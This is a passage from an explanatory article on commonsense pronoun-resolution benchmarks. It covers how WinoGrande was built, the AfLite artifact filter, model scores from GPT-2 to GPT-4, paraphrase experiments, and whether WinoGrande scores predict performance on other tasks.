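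Trinh and Le, by contrast, found that the special word drove the choice in 97 of 133 correct answers. The figure was only 18 of 45 for questions whose special word comes before the pronoun, where they used models that read text backwards. Both counts cover only correct answers, and neither includes GPT-2. They support the conclusion from the twins that the special word often decided the answer. But a model could also respond to the special word through association alone, so this evidence cannot show that it worked out the situation.

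The test can be read more modestly, as a measure of skill at working out what pronouns refer to. If schemas are the hard cases, a system that beats another on schemas should also beat it on easier pronouns. Ian Porada examined this in his doctoral thesis at McGill University, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*. He compared systems on five sets of schema-like questions and six sets of pronouns from existing texts, all converted into choices between two candidates.

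Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters and 32 solved examples in its prompt, got 82% right on WSC273. Maverick, a specialised program trained on text in which experts had marked what each expression refers to, got 71%. Maverick did better on ordinary text, scoring 90% to Llama's 84% on a collection that includes web forums and video blogs, and 94% to Llama's 88% on passages from English exams. Smaller Llama models, without solved examples, still generally beat an older rule-based program on both kinds of question.

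So models that do well on schemas also resolve most ordinary pronouns, but a higher score on schemas does not guarantee a higher score on ordinary text. Porada tested one possible reason, that Llama was not using clues such as gender and number, which schemas are designed to make useless. Stating the gender in the prompt raised its accuracy on one collection only from 86% to 87%, and stating the number did not help. Porada got better results by using Maverick for people and things that a passage mentions repeatedly and Llama for the rest. This combination matched or beat the better of the two systems on all three collections he reports. Keeping track of who a long passage is about seems to be a separate skill, which schemas hardly test because they are only one or two sentences long.

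## WinoGrande and the attempt to remove dataset artifacts

By mid-2019, fine-tuned models were scoring around 90% on a variant of the Winograd Schema Challenge. Sakaguchi and colleagues doubted that these models had acquired common sense. They suspected that people who write many questions repeat the same patterns without noticing, and that a model can learn these patterns and use them to answer correctly without common sense. To test this, they built WinoGrande, a much larger set of similar questions, and wrote a program to remove questions that a model could answer using such patterns.

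### Patterns across a whole dataset

Word association is visible in a single question, which is how human annotators could pick out the 37 associative questions in WSC273.

Other patterns show up only when many questions are compared. One WinoGrande question describes a monkey that enjoys playing with some balls and ignores some blocks, "because he found them exciting". The word "exciting" has no particular link to balls, and changing it to "dull" changes the answer from the balls to the blocks, so the question looks sound on its own. In another question, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was weak or strong. Both questions attach something positive to one option and something negative to the other, and the special word matches one of them. If hundreds of questions are built this way, a model trained on some of them can learn to match positive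 with positive and negative with negative, and can answer the rest by that rule alone.

Twin sentences don't protect against this rule, because the special word switches from positive to negative along with the answer. A model that follows the rule gets both twins right, so it does well under twin scoring too.

The rule that Sakaguchi and colleagues treat as spurious has some basis in common sense, since people do play with things that excite them and ignore things that bore them. But this one crude rule can be used to answer many questions that were meant to require different pieces of knowledge.

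### Collecting 77,000 questions

Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk wrote the questions in pairs. To keep them from reusing the same topics, Sakaguchi and colleagues had each worker choose a word from a random article on WikiHow, a how-to website, and use it in both sentences. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long and share at least 70% of its words with the other. Some pairs were about two people of the same gender, others about two physical objects. The questions have a blank in place of the pronoun, and the model chooses which of two options fills it.

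This produced about 77,000 questions. Three other workers then checked each one. A question passed if most of them answered it correctly, if they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and if the words near the pronoun did not give the answer away. About 53,000 questions passed.

### How the AfLite filter works

These checks covered one question at a time, so they could not find patterns like the one in the monkey question. To find such patterns, Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote a filtering algorithm called AfLite, which works on embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text. They used 6,000 of the questions to fine-tune RoBERTa, including 1,000 for checking its progress, and then discarded them. The fine-tuned model turned each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding.

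AfLite then trains linear classifiers, which multiply each number in an embedding by a weight, add up the results and choose an option according to the total. A classifier this simple can succeed only if the embeddings already indicate the right option in a way that many questions share. The filter repeats the following steps:

1. Train 64 linear classifiers, each on a different random selection of 10,000 questions, and have each one predict the answers to all the questions it did not train on.
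2. Give every question a score, which is the share of those predictions that were correct.
3. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
4. Start again with the questions that are left. Stop after a round that removes fewer than 500, or once no more than 10,000 remain.

In the first round, each of the 64 classifiers trains on 10,000 of the 47,000 questions and predicts the other 37,000, so each question is held out about 64 × 37/47 ≈ 50 times. If the classifiers get a question right in 40 of those 50 cases, its score is 40/50 = 0.80. That is above the threshold, so AfLite removes the question if its score is among the 500 highest. Otherwise the question stays and gets a new score in the next round.

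Removing 500 questions a round, the filter took about seventy rounds to reach the final 12,282. Scores became less reliable towards the end because, with about 12,500 questions left, each one was held out only about 13 times. A few lucky predictions could then push its score over the threshold.

To check the result, Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the distribution of embeddings for questions where the first option was correct with the distribution for questions where the second was. The KL divergence between them, which is zero when two distributions are identical, fell from 2.53 to 0.12 after AfLite filtering. Removing questions at random left it at 2.51, and a filter based on individual words lowered it only to 2.42, so most of the pattern did not lie in single words. However, part of the large drop is a product of the method, because AfLite used the same embeddings to choose which questions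 to remove.

AfLite also doesn't distinguish between the reasons a question is predictable. The embedding may make an answer easy to predict because RoBERTa picked up an accidental pattern or because it learned something relevant about the world, and AfLite can remove the question in either case. The remaining questions were hard for one particular model, and the removal of artifacts may account for only part of that difficulty.

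### Results on the filtered questions

Sakaguchi and colleagues used 1,767 of the remaining questions as the test set. The table compares scores on it with scores on WSC273.

| System | WSC273 | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Emami and colleagues' web search | 57.1% | 49.6% |
| Trinh and Le's language models | 63.7% | 50.9% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on Rahman and Ng's problems | 83.1% | 58.9% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% | 79.1% |
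| People (majority of three) | 96.5% | 94.0% |

People found the new questions nearly as easy as the old ones, but every system did worse. Trinh and Le's models fell to chance. A version of RoBERTa trained and tested on only the words near the blank scored 50.0%, so simple word associations there no longer helped much.

RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on 40,938 questions, more than three quarters of which AfLite had removed from the main set. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on only the 9,248 training questions that AfLite had kept, it scored at chance. With 10,234 questions drawn from the full training set, it scored 74.7%. RoBERTa evidently learned something from the rejected questions that helped on the filtered test. It may have learned traces of the same artifacts, which would mean the filter had not removed them completely. It may instead have gained real knowledge, or just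 learned how to do the task, which is easier to learn from easier questions.

The 90.1% on WSC273 is similarly ambiguous. Sakaguchi and colleagues offer two readings. The hopeful one is that WinoGrande is a good source of commonsense knowledge that carries over to other tests. In support, they point to COPA, a test that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Training RoBERTa on WinoGrande first raised its COPA score from 86.4% to 90.6%, although the two tests' questions look quite different. The other reading is that the older tests contain many artifacts of their own, and the high scores exaggerate how much common sense the models have. Sakaguchi and colleagues left later research to determine how much each contributed.

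A high score on twin sentences doesn't show which of these readings is right, because matching positive with positive and negative with negative gets both twins right. The COPA result is some evidence for the hopeful reading, since a pattern specific to pronoun questions would help less there. But people wrote COPA too, and a rule this general could work on both COPA and pronoun questions.

### What WinoGrande shows about GPT-2

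Sakaguchi and colleagues list GPT-2's 70.7% on WSC273 but did not test GPT-2 on WinoGrande. Their main worry, dataset artifacts, applies less directly to GPT-2. AfLite looks for patterns that a model can learn by training on part of a dataset and use on the rest, and GPT-2 was not trained this way. It could still have learned similar patterns from web pages, where, for example, people who love something often call it exciting.

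*Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (Shwartz, West and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, without fine-tuning, scored 54.8% on the WinoGrande test set, against 50.4% for always choosing the more common answer position. With 1,767 questions, that is about four standard deviations above guessing, so GPT-2 did slightly better than chance. Adding background statements generated by language models, such as a sentence about the purpose of an internship to a question about finding a job, raised the score only to 55.1%.

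Shwartz and colleagues scored the whole text, averaging over its length. On WSC273, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 had scored nearly five points lower with full scoring than with partial scoring, so 54.8% may be an underestimate. A results table in EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo 1.3B*, which describes a model the research group released in 2021, lists 59.4% for the same GPT-2. The table doesn't specify the scoring rule, but EleutherAI's standard testing software uses partial scoring, which would fit the higher figure.

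GPT-2 therefore dropped by 11 to 16 points between the two tests, but not all of that drop should be attributed to artifacts in WSC273. AfLite removed questions that RoBERTa's embeddings made easy, and RoBERTa, like GPT-2, had learned from large amounts of ordinary text. Many of the removed questions were probably easy for GPT-2 too, either because of an artifact or because both models knew the relevant fact. The crowdworkers who wrote WinoGrande were also less careful than the experts who wrote WSC273. Comparing GPT-2's scores on the kept and removed questions would at least separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the writing.

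Larger models did much better without training on WinoGrande. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) tested one with 280 billion parameters, which scored more than 20 points above a baseline that used only the answer options. The model's success can't come from patterns learned by training on the dataset's questions. GPT-2's low score therefore seems to reflect its small size more than a limit on what a model can learn from predicting words.

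### Flawed questions and rising scores

Kocijan and colleagues argue that many of the filtered questions are not Winograd schemas. In one, a doctor has diagnosed Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the model must say who had terrible nerves. It can answer simply by associating "nerves" with "anxiety". Another mentions "the square tablecloths" and then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. Others are hard to understand, including one about choosing knives over guns for a duel because one of the weapons "could partially injure them".

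AfLite also often removed one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the filtered questions have no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. The twins had limited any rule that ignores the special word to 50% accuracy. If only 44% of the questions still have a twin, such a rule gets half of those right but could get all the others right, so its maximum accuracy rises to 0.22 + 0.56 = 78%. An actual rule is unlikely to come close to that, because AfLite removed the most predictable questions. Still, the dataset lost a limit that applied to every such rule, and the filter that replaced it was tuned to one model.

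Scores rose quickly. In March 2020, Lin, Yang and colleagues reached 84.6% in *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas* by fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google model. Their two possible explanations were that the questions still contained artifacts a stronger model could exploit, or that the field was making at least some progress on common sense. The second would challenge an old assumption that common sense is hard to learn from text because nobody writes it down. Lin and colleagues suggest that in a large enough collection of text, somebody may have described, for example, trying to stuff a tuba into a backpack.

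By 2021, UNICORN had reached 91.2%. It was a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters and extra training on six commonsense datasets, including WinoGrande. Kocijan and colleagues saw little progress in commonsense reasoning over the same period and concluded that WinoGrande had delayed human-level scores only briefly.

General-purpose models have also scored well without fine-tuning on the dataset. GPT-3 reached 77.7% with solved examples in its prompt. *WinoWhat* lists 87.5% for GPT-4, also with solved examples, and 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. These scores date from 2020 to 2024, so they don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do. There is also little room for improvement. *WinoWhat* rejected 82 of the 1,267 validation questions (6.5%) for faults such as bad grammar or answers that word association gives away.

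### Paraphrasing the questions

The main experiment in *WinoWhat* tested whether models could still answer the validation questions when the questions were reworded. The researchers had five language models rewrite each question so that the blank came at the end, then checked the results and corrected 433 by hand. The trophy sentence, for example, could become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too large is the ___".

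Every model did worse on the new versions. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 78% to 70%, and its older 66-billion-parameter OPT fell from 69% to 58%. Memorisation of the original questions doesn't explain the drops, because none of the validation questions appeared in full in the Pythia models' public training data, yet the largest Pythia model fell from 63% to 52%. The researchers took the drops as a sign that WinoGrande overestimates reasoning ability.

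However, the scoring changed along with the wording. The researchers used partial scoring on the original questions, but the paraphrases have no words after the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. This brings back the advantage for common words that Trinh and Le had found with full scoring. The researchers prefer the new method because partial scoring can reward a phrase that merely sounds natural after one option, but they accept that the change in scoring could explain the drop.

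Their results for Gemma 2 show how much the testing procedure can matter. In their tests, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 66% on the original questions, nearly 18 points below the 83.7% they cite from its developers. That gap is larger than the drop that paraphrasing caused in any model they tested on the validation set. Differences in the prompt or the exact version of the model may explain it.

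### Whether WinoGrande scores predict anything else

Even a flawed test is useful if models that do well on it also do well on other tasks that require common sense. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked this with 23 models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's scores on WinoGrande, three other commonsense tests and revised versions of all four against its scores on eight other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm and understanding indirect requests.

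WinoGrande predicted model rankings well on one of these tasks, which tests whether a model can keep track of a character's false beliefs. The rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models in the same order. The average across all eight tasks was only 0.34. A model's rank typically differed by about six places between WinoGrande and another task, and about one of the top three models on WinoGrande was also in the top three on the other task.

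The paraphrased questions from *WinoWhat* predicted the other tasks no better than the originals did. Their correlation with the false-belief task was 0.35, and their average correlation across the eight tasks was 0.25. If paraphrasing had removed artifacts and made the questions a purer measure of common sense, one would expect the correlations to rise. The revised versions of the other three tests brought no reliable improvement either.

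Even the strong correlation with false beliefs may reflect general ability, because a test of mathematics and formal logic also predicted performance on that task. After Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, model family and scores on tests unrelated to common sense, no correlation between a commonsense test and another task remained statistically significant. But the study included only 23 models and could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a separate analysis, they predicted each model family's scores using data from the other five. Adding the commonsense tests clearly improved the predictions for false beliefs and for a task about the physical consequences of actions, but not for sarcasm or reading a speaker's emotions.
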